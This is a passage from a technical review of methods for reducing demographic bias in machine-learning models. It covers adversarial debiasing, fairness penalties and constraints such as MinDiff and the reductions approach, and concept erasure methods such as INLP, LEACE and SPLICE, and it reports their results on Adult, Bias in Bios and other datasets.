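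Beutel and colleagues argued that a sample containing both incomes leads to demographic parity, but that depends on how the sample is balanced. If all four combinations of gender and income are equally common, income doesn't help in guessing gender, so the adversary would not penalize a perfect predictor of income. In the real population, however, that predictor's parity gap would equal the difference in base rates between men and women.

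Their most practical finding was that training the adversary on as few as 500 examples, or 1.5% of the training data, had a significant effect in most cases. This is useful when people's protected attributes are private or expensive to collect.

### Early results on Adult

Edwards and Storkey tested their method on Adult and on hospital records of about 100,000 diabetes patients. For the hospital data, the task was to predict readmission, and the protected attribute was whether the patient was white. They compared their method with the prototypes of Zemel and colleagues, scoring each by its accuracy minus t times its parity gap, with t ranging from 0 to 3. The adversarial method scored higher at every value of t. The difference was statistically significant for most values of t on Adult and for values up to about 2 on the hospital data. Giving the adversary more weight narrowed the gap only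 up to a point.

Zhang and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the Adult dataset to satisfy equalized odds, using an adversary that received the model's output and the true label. They published full counts, so readers can see what changed.

| Result on the test data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 84.5% |
| True positive rate, women | 55.1% | 55.4% |
| True positive rate, men | 63.3% | 56.5% |
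| False positive rate, women | 2.5% | 6.5% |
| False positive rate, men | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| Demographic parity gap | 17.2 points | 10.0 points |

The true positive rate gap fell from 8.2 to 1.1 percentage points and the false positive rate gap from 6.7 to 0.5, while accuracy fell by 1.5 points. This is a clear success on the chosen measure, but the model correctly identified only two more high-earning women than before, and 222 fewer high-earning men. The parity gap remained at 10 points, which equalized odds allows.

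The same paper used an adversary on word analogies. To complete "he is to she as doctor is to …", the original model ranked "nurse", "nanny" and "fiancée" highest. After training against the adversary, "nurse" was still first, followed by "obstetrician" and "pediatrician".

### How training fails

Adversarial training is harder to get right than ordinary training, because each part keeps changing the problem the other has to solve. As a result, training can fail to settle. For example, suppose the encoder adjusts a number u to lower the product u·v, while the adversary adjusts a number v to raise it. The balance point is u = v = 0. With steps of size η, each update changes u by −ηv and v by +ηu, so u² + v² grows by a factor of 1 + η², and the two numbers spiral away from the balance point however small the steps are.

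Real networks don't always behave this badly. Acuna, Law and colleagues showed in *Domain Adversarial Training* (2022) that training with gradient reversal can settle near a suitable balance point, but that this guarantee can fail if the step size is above a limit. When training is unstable, the losses oscillate without settling or suddenly spike. Runs with identical settings may also end with very different gaps.

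The obvious remedy for instability is to take smaller steps. Acuna and colleagues replaced the usual update with Runge-Kutta methods, which calculate the gradient at several trial points before each step. This improved results on domain adaptation, rather than fairness, by up to 3.5% with less than half the training iterations. *Domain-adversarial training of multi-speaker TTS* (2020), a paper on synthetic speech, reports that instability can also arise when one unusual example produces a huge gradient. The remedy is to cap the gradient's size.

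Zhang and colleagues had trouble with models getting stuck close to demographic parity when they were aiming for equalized odds. It helped to raise the adversary's weight gradually, in proportion to the square root of the number of training steps, while shrinking the predictor's step size. They also removed the component of the task gradient along the adversary's gradient, so that learning the task could not help the adversary.

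A weak adversary is harder to detect, because its log loss stays near chance, just as it does after successful mitigation. Chance is about 0.69 for two equal groups and 0.64 for women and men on Adult. If the parity gap stays wide while the adversary appears to be guessing at random, the adversary may be too weak. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) notes that a stronger adversary may still find bias that a weak one missed, and suggests training against several adversaries of increasing strength. Engineers can also raise the adversary's learning rate, which is five times the encoder's in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026).

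An adversary can also be too strong. If its loss stays near zero, the encoder receives only a weak gradient and the gap hardly changes. Edwards and Storkey tried pausing the adversary's updates when its accuracy exceeded 90% and the encoder's updates when that accuracy fell below 60%, which sometimes helped.

In a collapse, the encoder gives everyone the same representation. The model looks perfectly fair because the adversary's loss is at chance and the parity gap is zero, but the task loss has risen to that of a model that ignores its input, about 0.56 on Adult. A model that predicts a low income for everyone in Adult is still right about 75% of the time, so the collapse may be hard to notice from accuracy alone. A lower strength or a larger weight on rebuilding the data can prevent collapse. Kairouz and colleagues set a hard limit on how far the representation may depart from the original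 data, and minimised the information about the attribute within that limit.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly keeps the basic design. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) combines gradient reversal with a loss that trains a language model to rely on the evidence people give as reasons for a label. *FairITR* (2026), a method for choosing treatments for individuals, applies the adversary to a hidden layer and proves that the decisions are independent of the protected attribute if training reaches the global optimum. The survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) describes versions for speech that concentrate the reversal on the parts of a recording where cues to the speaker's group are strongest, and lists instability and incomplete removal as remaining problems.

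*Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (2025) trains the encoder to maximise the entropy of the adversary's guesses, which pushes them towards complete uncertainty. Maximising the adversary's loss can instead make it confidently wrong, and then anyone who reverses its guesses knows the attribute. On the Adult dataset, the paper reports a task accuracy of 85% and an adversary accuracy of 62%, compared with an adversary accuracy of 65% to 68% for earlier methods. But always guessing "man" would be right about 67% of the time, so the 62% seems to reflect the adversary used for testing more than how well the method hides gender.

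*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes a more substantial change. The user sets a limit on the parity gap and a confidence level, such as 90%. The method trains an encoder on one part of the data, trains an adversary on the resulting representations, then measures how well the adversary does on people whose data it set aside. If the upper end of the confidence interval is above the limit, the method returns no model.

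Luo and colleagues trained each method 20 times per setting on three datasets, including Adult. Their own method kept the gap within the limit at least 90% of the time. Several older methods, including the one by Madras and colleagues, met the limit on validation data but often broke it on new data. This solves the problem of gaps that look small only on the data used to tune the model. A weak adversary is still a problem, because the guarantee assumes an optimal adversary and the method can only use one it has trained.

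Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, used 24,000 synthetic CVs, each with an unbiased hiring score and one deliberately biased by gender. They trained models on the biased scores, as a real company might have to, and checked how many of the 100 truly best candidates appeared in each model's top 100. With text representations from the language model RoBERTa, adversarial training through gradient reversal raised the share of the best women found from 35% to 69%, while the share of the best men stayed at 90%. The gap between women and men narrowed for all nine text encoders they tested.

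Deleting names, pronouns and titles from the biographies worked better than using an adversary. For RoBERTa, deletion alone reduced the gap from 55 to 13 percentage points, while the adversary alone reduced it to 21. Adding the adversary after deletion narrowed the remaining gap for five encoders and widened it for four. The smaller differences mean little, because the best 100 include only about 50 women and 50 men, so one person changes a group's share by two points. Still, deleting explicit clues is probably worth trying before using an adversary on text.

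Other researchers have dropped the adversary because it is unstable. *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers* (2025) trains the encoder to make the groups' distributions match, comparing them directly with a mathematical summary called the characteristic function.

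## Adding a penalty or constraint during training

Adversarial training uses a second model to detect bias. A simpler approach is to write the bias into the training loss as a formula:

L_total = L_task + λ · (measured bias)

The training program calculates both terms on each batch of examples and adjusts the model to lower the total. The strength λ sets how much the task loss can rise for a given drop in the measured bias. With λ = 2, a drop of 0.01 in the measured bias offsets a rise of up to 0.02 in the task loss.

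The bias measure has to be differentiable, meaning it changes smoothly as the model's values change, or the program can't calculate a useful gradient. The demographic parity gap isn't differentiable because it is based on counts of yes decisions, and a tiny change to the model usually doesn't change any decisions. Most penalties therefore use predicted probabilities, and the simplest is the difference between the groups' average probabilities.

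This substitute can miss a large gap. Suppose anyone with a probability above 0.5 gets a yes. Everyone in group 1 has a probability of 0.55, while in group 2, 60% of people have 0.85 and 40% have 0.10. Both groups average 0.55, so the penalty is zero. But all of group 1 gets a yes, and only 60% of group 2 does.

A constraint caps the bias instead:

minimise L_task, subject to measured bias ≤ ε

With a penalty, the engineer chooses a weight, λ, that sets how much performance to trade for a smaller gap, then measures the gap after training. A constraint instead sets the largest acceptable gap, ε, and the engineer finds out after training how much performance was lost. The two are closely related in practice, since a common way to enforce a constraint is to add a penalty and let the program adjust λ until the gap is no larger than ε.

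### A penalty based on names

Romanov and colleagues designed a penalty that uses people's names instead of their gender or race. Employers often lack gender and race data, and antidiscrimination law can restrict its use even when the aim is to reduce bias. The penalty increases when the probability the model assigns to a person's true occupation is correlated with their name. Only the training loss uses the names, so the finished classifier doesn't need them.

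They represented each name by averaging pretrained word embeddings for the first and last names. Below, n is this average and p is the predicted probability of the person's true occupation. They tried two versions of the penalty.

The cluster version sorts the names into k clusters with similar embeddings. For each occupation c, it calculates

l_c = 1/(k(k − 1)) · Σ (p̄_u − p̄_v)²

The sum runs over all pairs of different clusters u and v, and p̄_u is the average p among people in occupation c whose names are in cluster u. If surgeons with names in a mostly female cluster have an average p of 0.5 and those in a mostly male cluster have an average of 0.7, the squared difference is 0.04. The penalty is the average of l_c over all occupations.

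The covariance version needs no clusters. For each occupation, it calculates

l_c = average of (p − p̄)·(n − n̄)

where p̄ and n̄ are the averages for that occupation. Since n is a list of numbers, l_c is a list too, with one covariance for each position in the embedding. The penalty is the average over occupations of ‖l_c‖, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It is zero when p has no linear relationship with any position in the embedding.

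Both versions compare only people with the same true occupation. They therefore aim at the true positive rate gap.

Romanov and colleagues tested the penalties on Adult and Bias in Bios with a single-layer neural network. They measured performance by the balanced true positive rate, which is the average of the true positive rates for all classes. To combine the gaps for different occupations, they squared them, averaged the squares and took the square root, so that large gaps count more. These are the results for λ = 2, with the gaps in percentage points:

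| Data and penalty | Balanced true positive rate | Gender gap | Race gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, none | 79.5% | 29.9 | 12.0 |
| Adult, cluster | 79.3% | 25.9 | 8.5 |
| Adult, covariance | 79.0% | 16.3 | 8.0 |
| Bios, none | 78.8% | 17.3 | 5.1 |
| Bios, cluster | 78.1% | 16.5 | 4.7 |
| Bios, covariance | 77.9% | 16.9 | 4.8 |
| Bios without first names and pronouns, none | 78.5% | 11.1 | 4.9 |
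| Bios without first names and pronouns, cluster | 77.8% | 11.2 | 4.6 |
| Bios without first names and pronouns, covariance | 77.5% | 10.8 | 4.6 |

On Adult, the covariance penalty nearly halved the gender gap and lowered performance by half a point. Raising λ to 6 reduced the gender gap to 4.6 points and the race gap to 3.8, but also lowered the balanced true positive rate by 7.3%. The gender gap reached zero only when the balanced rate fell to 50%, which a model can get by giving everyone the same answer.

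The Adult results are weaker evidence than they seem. Adult contains no names, so the researchers gave each person a random first name typical of that person's recorded race and gender, which means the names encode the labels that the method is supposed to do without. The inputs also included columns for sex and race, so training could lower the penalty just by moving the weights on those columns towards zero, which it did.

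On Bios, which has real names, the penalty reduced the gender gap by less than one point. Deleting first names and pronouns reduced it by 6.2 points and lowered performance less, and adding the penalty after the deletion made almost no further difference. The penalty had little effect partly because of overfitting, where a model learns details of its training data that don't hold for new data. The classifier had more than 11,000 words as inputs. At λ = 2, the gender gap was only 5 points on the training data, but most of that improvement disappeared on new biographies.

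### What a name can stand for

Romanov and colleagues sorted the names in Bios into 12 clusters to check what the embeddings capture. Six clusters contained mostly white people and three contained mostly non-white people, including one with mostly Asian names. Two clusters were mostly female and one was mostly male. Name embeddings also reflect age, nationality and religion, so one penalty can address several attributes at once, as well as combinations such as race and gender.

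But a name can only stand for a characteristic that affects what people are called. It reveals little about disability or sexual orientation, for example. It can also suggest the wrong group, as when a Black woman has a name that is more common among white women. The cluster version can only reduce differences between groups that the clusters happen to separate.

Ambiguous names are less of a problem because the penalty changes the weights that apply to everyone. If it stops a mention of softball from counting against software engineers, a woman called Alex benefits too. A system that guessed gender from names when making decisions might mistake her for a man and fail to correct for bias against her.

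The researchers had no record of anyone's race in Bios, so they inferred it from names. The race results therefore can't show whether the penalty failed people whose names suggest the wrong race.

### Capping the gap with reweighted examples

Agarwal and colleagues used a constraint. For demographic parity, each group's share of yeses has to be within ε of the share for everyone, so two groups can differ by at most 2ε. They turned this into a single expression called the Lagrangian:

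L(Q, λ) = error(Q) + Σ λ_k · (amount by which Q exceeds cap k)

Q is the classifier. Each cap has its own multiplier λ_k, which cannot be negative. The amount is negative if the classifier stays below the cap.

The expression defines a game between two players. One chooses the classifier to make L as small as possible, and the other chooses the multipliers to make L as large as possible, within a limit on their total. The second player gains by raising the multipliers on any caps the classifier exceeds, which makes breaking them more expensive for the first player. The program plays the game in rounds:

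1. It starts with equal multipliers.
2. It trains the classifier that minimises L for the current multipliers.
3. It measures how far this classifier is above or below each cap and adjusts the multipliers accordingly.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until neither player could gain more than a small, preset amount by changing strategy.

Agarwal and colleagues showed that the second step is ordinary classification with weighted examples. The multipliers set an extra penalty for each yes, depending on the person's group. In the example of the 1,000 applicants, suppose the current classifier accepts too many people from group 1. The multipliers might then raise the penalty for a yes by 0.2 in group 1 and lower it by 0.2 in group 2.

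For a qualified applicant in group 1, a no is an error with a penalty of 1, and a yes now has a penalty of 0.2. The program therefore trains on this person with the label "yes" and a weight of 0.8, the difference between the two penalties. For an unqualified applicant in group 1, a yes has a penalty of 1.2 and a no has none, so the label is "no" and the weight is 1.2. In group 2 the weights are reversed, with 1.2 for qualified applicants and 0.8 for unqualified ones. If the extra penalty rises above 1, the label for qualified applicants in group 1 changes to "no", and the program trains on them as if they were unqualified.

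Any learning algorithm that accepts weights can do this step, and its code needs no information about fairness or the protected attribute. Agarwal and colleagues call their method a reduction because it reduces a new problem to a series of familiar ones. The method needs the protected attribute during training to calculate the weights, but not afterwards.

The result is a randomised classifier. For each applicant, the program picks one of the classifiers from the different rounds at random and uses its answer. This can meet some caps with higher accuracy than any single classifier. For example, if one classifier's acceptance rate is 10 percentage points higher for group 1 than for group 2, and another's is 10 points higher for group 2, using each half the time gives a gap of zero. But two identical applicants can get different answers by chance, which would be hard to defend to the one who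 was rejected.

Engineers who want a single fixed classifier can instead try a grid of multipliers and choose the best result. With two groups, this means varying one number for demographic parity or two for equalized odds. With four groups, it means varying three or six, which Agarwal and colleagues considered too much computation. They also point out that their method can't enforce predictive parity or calibration, because those measures compare people who received the same prediction, and each new classifier changes which people those are.

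They tested the method on the Adult dataset, an American dataset on reoffending, another on bar exam results, and a Dutch census. They compared it with changing the weights or labels of the training data once, before training, and with adjusting a finished model's predictions. Within statistical uncertainty, the method matched or beat these alternatives. Most methods removed much of the gap between groups with little loss of accuracy, although error rose more on the Dutch data. Adjusting finished predictions also closed the gaps, but it sometimes caused more errors, and it requires knowing each person's group at the time of the decision.

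This method constrains only the predictions, although Waseem and colleagues cited it as an example of altering a model's representation. It works even with models that have no encoder, such as boosted decision trees, which combine many small sets of yes-or-no rules and were one of the two learning algorithms in the experiments. Retraining a neural network on new weights may change its representation as a side effect, but the protected attribute may remain just as easy to read from it.

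### Matching whole distributions

The example with probabilities of 0.55 showed that two groups can have the same average and very different outcomes. Correlation has the same weakness, because the correlation between prediction and group is zero whenever the two groups' average predictions are equal, however different the distributions are.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the whole distributions. In its squared form, which is the usual penalty, it is

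MMD² = average similarity within group 1 + average similarity within group 2 − 2 · average similarity between the groups

As with HSIC, a kernel measures the similarity between two predictions. If both groups' predictions have the same distribution, predictions are on average as similar across groups as within them, and the terms cancel. *Invariant Causal Mechanisms through Distribution Matching* (2022) notes that, with a suitable kernel and unlimited data, MMD is zero only when the distributions are equal. In the example, the correlation is zero, but a Gaussian kernel with a width of 0.1 gives a squared MMD of about 1.5, close to its maximum of 2.

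With two groups and the same kernel, HSIC is squared MMD times a constant that depends on the group sizes. It is more useful when there are many groups or the attribute is continuous, such as age. *Fair Kernel Learning* (2017) was an early proposal to use it as a penalty on predictions. A linear kernel takes much less computation, but as *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* (2026) points out, it controls only linear dependence, so it would also miss the gap in the example.

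### Production use at Google

Google has described using such penalties in its products. *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier that predicts whether an item breaks a product policy. Google then acts against items it flags, much as a website removes an abusive comment, so a false positive harms an innocent user. The researchers measured how many times higher the false positive rate was for items from a given group than for other items. They don't name the product or the groups.

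Few users had shared their demographic details, so any method had to work with a small labelled sample and make decisions without demographic data. The penalty was λ times the absolute correlation between the prediction and group membership, calculated only on items that followed the policy.

For Group 1, the original linear model had a ratio of 2.62. Replacing it with a small neural network, without any fairness method, lowered the ratio to 1.44. Adding an adversary to the network lowered it to 1.04, and adding the correlation penalty instead lowered it to 1.05. The penalty was about as effective as the adversary, but most of the improvement came from using a better model.

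Beutel and colleagues preferred the penalty because it made training more stable. Prost and Beutel (2020), in *Mitigating Unfair Bias in ML Models with the MinDiff Framework*, reported that the adversary had ruined models during training too often, which slowed product teams down and made new teams wary of trying it.

The results for Group 2 were less encouraging. Applying penalties for both groups together lowered Group 2's ratio to 1.11, but its false positive rate did not fall, so the ratio can only have improved because the rate for everyone else rose.

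Prost, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching*, replaced the correlation with MMD and named the general approach MinDiff. On Adult, they tried to close the gap in false positive rates between women and men. The correlation penalty reduced the gap to 0.02, but accuracy fell from 85% to 65%. A model that predicted a low income for everyone would be more accurate and have no gap. With MMD, the gap fell below 0.01 while accuracy stayed above 83%.

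They also tested MMD in two production systems. In a classifier similar to the earlier one, the protected group's false positive rate was 5.22 times the majority's with the correlation penalty and 2.82 times with MMD. Even with MMD, then, items that should not have been flagged were almost three times as likely to be flagged if they came from the protected group rather than the majority. In a recommender system, the correlation penalty had already reduced the gap in ranking accuracy by 60%, and MMD removed 65% of the remaining gap. Performance on the main task stayed about the same in both systems.

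According to Prost and Beutel, Google had launched improvements to several content moderation classifiers by November 2020, and it released MinDiff as part of a free software library. All these results come from Google's own staff, who could not publish the underlying error rates.

### Closing one gap can widen another

More recent work shows that a penalty can narrow one gap while widening another. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared four standard penalties: the difference in average predictions, MMD between representations, and HSIC and mutual information between the prediction and the attribute. On Adult, with gender as the attribute, all four reduced the demographic parity gap from 16.5 percentage points to between 0.7 and 2.7, while accuracy fell from 85.6% to about 82%. But the true positive rate gap widened from 8.4 points to between 12 and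 20. With race as the attribute, both gaps narrowed.

Women and men have different base rates, which makes this kind of conflict likely, as it did for the 1,000 applicants. Liu and colleagues proposed a penalty based on the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence, which compares the shapes of two distributions and is less sensitive to differences in scale. The penalty reduced both gaps to about 2 points, with an accuracy of 83.3%. But when base rates are unequal, closing both gaps leaves women with a higher false positive rate than men.

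In *FairSplit*, Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026) found the same conflict. For each method, they chose the setting with the smallest parity gap among those that kept at least 95% of the ordinary model's average precision, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. On Adult, an HSIC penalty on the predictions reduced the parity gap from 19.4 to 1.9 points but increased the true positive rate gap from 9.3 to 27.8. An adversary left a parity gap of 6.1 points, and its results varied about ten times as much between runs.

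Their own method applies HSIC to the representation. It divides the representation's positions into a fair part, which the classifier uses, and a sensitive part, which it doesn't use. A position belongs to the fair part if its values vary less among people with the same label than among people in the same group. One HSIC term reduces the information about the group in the fair part, and another increases it in the sensitive part.

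On a set of celebrity photographs, where the task was to predict whether a face had been labelled attractive, the parity gap between women and men was 52.8 points. An HSIC penalty on the whole representation reduced it to 26.6, and the split reduced it to 18.3 with similar performance. On Adult, the split reduced the parity gap to 1.0 point without widening the true positive rate gap. However, a nonlinear probe could still recover the attribute from the fair part.

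The results on photographs also show that these penalties depend on good demographic data. The gap was 28.0 points when 30% of the gender labels were missing, still far below the original, but the benefit disappeared when 30% of the labels were wrong.

### What developers adopt

Das, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, searched GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, to see which methods developers use. They found 204 projects that use any of 13 fairness libraries. About 70% were tutorials or other learning exercises. The other 60 addressed practical problems such as credit approval and predicting disease.

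Among the mitigation methods in those 60 projects, 44.8% worked during training, 37.9% changed the data beforehand and 17.2% adjusted the predictions afterwards. Fairness constraints, which include the method of Agarwal and colleagues, accounted for 20.7%, the same share as resampling or reweighting the data. Multi-objective methods, which include adversarial training, accounted for 13.8%. The project counts that Das and colleagues list don't quite match these percentages, but constraints are still tied with resampling and ahead of multi-objective methods.

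Availability probably explains part of this, so the figures are better evidence of which methods are easy to install than of which work best. The two most popular libraries, IBM's AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn, include the reduction, while none of the 13 libraries offers the name-based penalty. The study did not cover the library that contains MinDiff, and public code is a poor guide to what companies use internally.

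Even popular methods can be hard to choose between. *BiMi Sheets* found no clear statement in the documentation for Fairlearn's reductions of which kinds of protected attribute the method supports, such as attributes with more than two groups, although Agarwal and colleagues had designed it to handle these.

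## Removing a protected attribute from a finished representation

Adversaries and penalties change a model while it trains, so they don't help someone who has a finished encoder and can't retrain it. A recruiting firm might download BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and train only a small classifier on the representations BERT produces. Concept erasure leaves the encoder unchanged and edits each representation it produces, so that a probe can no longer recover the protected attribute. The edit should change as little else as possible, since the firm still needs the representations to predict occupations.

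### Deleting directions

Tolga Bolukbasi and co-authors proposed a simple edit for word embeddings in 2016. As Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues recount in *Null It Out* (2020), they subtracted the embedding of "she" from that of "he", did the same for other such pairs, and worked out the main direction of the differences. If g is that direction, with length 1, a neutral word with the embedding z becomes

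z′ = z − (z·g) g

The product z·g measures how far z extends in the direction g, so subtracting that much of g from z, an operation called projection, leaves a vector z′ with nothing in that direction. With g = (0.6, 0.8) and z = (1, 2), z·g is 2.2 and z′ is (−0.32, 0.24), which is at right angles to g. The method is limited here because somebody has to choose the word pairs, and gender also appears in directions the pairs miss. This is partly why Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg still found bias in embeddings edited this way.

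Ravfogel and colleagues let the data determine the directions. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), works in rounds:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the representations.
2. Delete the direction of the classifier's weights from every representation, using the formula above.
3. Train a new classifier on the edited representations, and repeat until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the larger group.

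One experiment used embeddings of 7,500 words that leaned towards "he", 7,500 that leaned towards "she" and 7,500 neutral words. At first, a linear classifier could tell male-leaning from female-leaning words every time. After 35 rounds of removal, its accuracy was 49.3%, but a small neural network was still right 85.0% of the time.

Each round of INLP also deletes any other information that lies in the same direction. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) tried to remove information about parts of speech from BERT's 768-dimensional representations. Twenty rounds of INLP deleted 360 dimensions, while their own method deleted 17. Even after the twenty rounds of INLP, a linear classifier could still predict parts of speech better than by guessing.

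When an attribute has two groups, removing one direction can be enough to hide it from linear classifiers. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) removed only the direction between the groups' average embeddings. This hid gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed words' nearest neighbours less, although INLP gave better WEAT scores.

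R-LACE, which Ravfogel and other co-authors published in 2022, finds the projection through a game, much as in adversarial training:

max over P, min over w: L(w·Pz, a)

P is a projection, w contains the weights of a linear classifier that guesses the attribute a, and L is that classifier's loss. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) notes that limiting the rank of the edit keeps P from deleting everything. Because the encoder stays frozen, far fewer parts change during training than in adversarial training, but the game still needs many gradient steps. When Belrose and colleagues applied R-LACE to BERT's representations of Bias in Bios, a small edit brought a linear classifier's accuracy at guessing gender close to chance, which INLP did not achieve.

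### Equal averages

Belrose and colleagues showed that all this searching is unnecessary, because there is an exact condition for hiding an attribute from linear predictors. Every group must have the same mean representation:

E[z | a = 1] = E[z | a = 2]

The proof starts from the fact that a linear predictor's average score for a group equals its score for the group's mean representation. With a convex loss, such as the log loss used in logistic regression, the average loss over a group is at least as high as the loss at the group's average score. If the groups have the same mean representation, they also have the same average score, so the predictor could do at least as well by giving everyone that score. Conversely, if no linear predictor can beat a constant under any convex loss, the means must be equal.

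Many projections satisfy this condition. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the representations least, measured by the average squared distance. For two groups, its formula simplifies to

z′ = z − t·δ, with t = δᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ

Here δ is the difference between the group means, μ is the overall mean and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers in the representation vary together. Like the method of Haghighatkhah and colleagues, LEACE subtracts a multiple of δ from each representation, but it uses the covariances to choose the multiple, so it distorts the data less when the numbers are correlated. The calculation needs no gradient steps and was about 100 times faster than R-LACE.

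### Four people and a loophole

Suppose a representation consists of two numbers. Group A has one person at (2, 1) and one at (2, −1), and group B has two people, both at (0, 0). The group means are (2, 0) and (0, 0), so they differ only in the first coordinate. Projecting out that coordinate sets it to 0 for everyone, which moves group A to (0, 1) and (0, −1) and leaves group B at (0, 0). Both means are now (0, 0). LEACE would set everyone's first coordinate to 1 instead of 0, but this doesn't affect what follows.

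The best logistic regression can now do is give everyone a 50% chance of belonging to group A, for a log loss of 0.69. If it raises the probability as the second coordinate rises, the loss falls for the person at 1 but rises by more for the person at −1.

But a linear classifier that guesses "group A" whenever the second coordinate is above 0.5 classifies three out of four people correctly. Logistic regression doesn't produce this rule because the rule's error on the fourth person is so large. A score of 2 × (second coordinate − 0.5), for example, would give an average log loss of 1.00. So the example passes the test in *LEACE*, which uses convex losses, but fails the test in *Null It Out*, which requires that no linear classifier be more accurate than always guessing the larger group.

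The same loophole affects decisions. If a company accepted everyone whose second coordinate was above 0.5, it would accept half of group A and nobody from group B, a demographic parity gap of 0.5. LEACE makes the groups' average scores equal for every linear predictor, but equal averages don't guarantee a small gap in acceptance rates. Penalties on average probabilities have the same limitation.

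A nonlinear probe can identify the group perfectly, because the absolute value of the second coordinate is 1 for everyone in group A and 0 for everyone in group B.

### The gap within each occupation

Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to remove gender from BERT's representations on the Bias in Bios dataset. Accuracy in predicting occupations fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the true positive rate gap, combined over all occupations, fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the occupation classifier on the erased representations, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap widened to 0.158. This is discouraging because people who receive erased representations will usually train their own classifier on them.

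One likely reason is that LEACE equalises the average representations of all women and all men, while the true positive rate gap compares women and men in the same occupation. He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that if the attribute is associated with the label, an edit can't equalise the groups' averages both overall and among people with the same label unless it also removes all linear information about the label.

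The example of the 1,000 job applicants shows why. Half of group 1 is qualified, compared with 30% of group 2. Suppose a linear score averages 1 point higher for qualified applicants than for unqualified ones in each group. This difference adds 0.5 points to group 1's average and 0.3 to group 2's. For the two averages to be equal, applicants in group 1 must score 0.2 points lower on average than equally qualified applicants in group 2. Among applicants with the same label, the score therefore contains information about their group.

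He and colleagues therefore developed task-conditional LEACE, which equalises the attribute groups' mean representations among people with the same task label but lets the overall means differ. This is close to equalized odds, whereas ordinary LEACE is closer to demographic parity. Fitting the task-conditional version requires examples labelled with both the task and the attribute, but the finished edit is a single formula that works without either label. Ravfogel and colleagues had used a rougher version of the idea in 2020, training the classifier in each round of INLP on people from a single occupation.

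The main test of the new version, on medical privacy, was to detect a collapsed lung in 19,237 chest X-rays while hiding whether the patient had a chest tube, which is a treatment for that condition. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. After ordinary LEACE, a probe could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. The task-conditional version recovered most of the accuracy that linear classifiers had lost with LEACE, and its leakage within each diagnosis stayed within a preset margin of LEACE's.

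### Keeping what the task needs

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, kept LEACE's condition and added another. Their method, SPLICE, looks for the projection P that changes the representations least while satisfying

P·Cov(z, a) = 0 and P·Cov(z, y) = Cov(z, y)

The first equation prevents linear predictors from recovering the attribute, and the second preserves the covariance between the representation and the task label y. Both can hold unless the label and the attribute covary with the representation in the same direction. With two groups, SPLICE again subtracts a multiple of δ from each representation, but uses multiples that leave the covariance with the label unchanged.

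LEACE and SPLICE delete the same direction, so the representations they leave contain the same linear information, arranged differently. Holstege and colleagues proved that a linear classifier retrained on either one makes identical predictions if it is trained without regularisation, the common practice of penalising large weights. SPLICE's added condition therefore affects predictions only when the training is regularised or the old classifier is kept.

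For the regularised case, they trained on subsets of Bias in Bios that varied in how strongly being a professor was associated with being a man, and tested on data without that association. SPLICE's advantage over LEACE grew as the association became stronger. For the case where nobody retrains the final layer, they used Llama language models and the words "he" and "she". They wanted to remove stereotypes, such as that plumbers are men, and keep facts, such as that a waitress is a woman. In Llama 2 7B, a one-unit rise in a profession's stereotype score originally multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 3.6, and the same rise in its factual score multiplied them by 15.7. After LEACE, the multipliers were 0.85 and 12.1, and after SPLICE they were 0.79 and 24.3.

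An odds ratio of 1 means no effect, so both methods removed the stereotype and slightly overshot. SPLICE also made the factual effect much stronger than in the original model, so preserving a covariance evidently doesn't preserve the model's behaviour. Holstege and colleagues add that SPLICE can badly distort representations and sometimes fails in a model's middle layers.

### Hiding the attribute from nonlinear probes

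None of these linear methods would stop a probe from using the absolute value in the four-person example. Belrose and colleagues suspected that no practical method could block every nonlinear probe without ruining the representation, unless someone knew in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, a representation could contain the attribute in encrypted form. Later researchers have pursued the more modest goal of matching the groups' whole distributions closely enough that strong probes do little better than guessing.

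*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) does this with density matching, a projection that keeps the r dimensions that minimise the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the groups. Keeping fewer dimensions hides more. The method works better after a LEACE-style projection has made the group means equal. In the four-person example, it would have to delete the second coordinate too, because the groups' distributions differ there.

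On Bias in Bios, a nonlinear probe recovered gender from the original BERT representations 99.4% of the time, and a classifier predicted occupation correctly 80.0% of the time. With 150 of the 768 dimensions left, the probe's accuracy fell to 55.9%, close to the 53.5% achieved by always guessing "man", and occupation accuracy fell to 65.5%. A milder setting with 250 dimensions gave an occupation accuracy of 70.1% and narrowed the true positive rate gap from 0.156 to 0.106.

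A projection can only delete whole directions, even when just part of the information in them concerns gender. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, used a neural network instead and changed the representation gradually. Each round of Obliviator has two steps:

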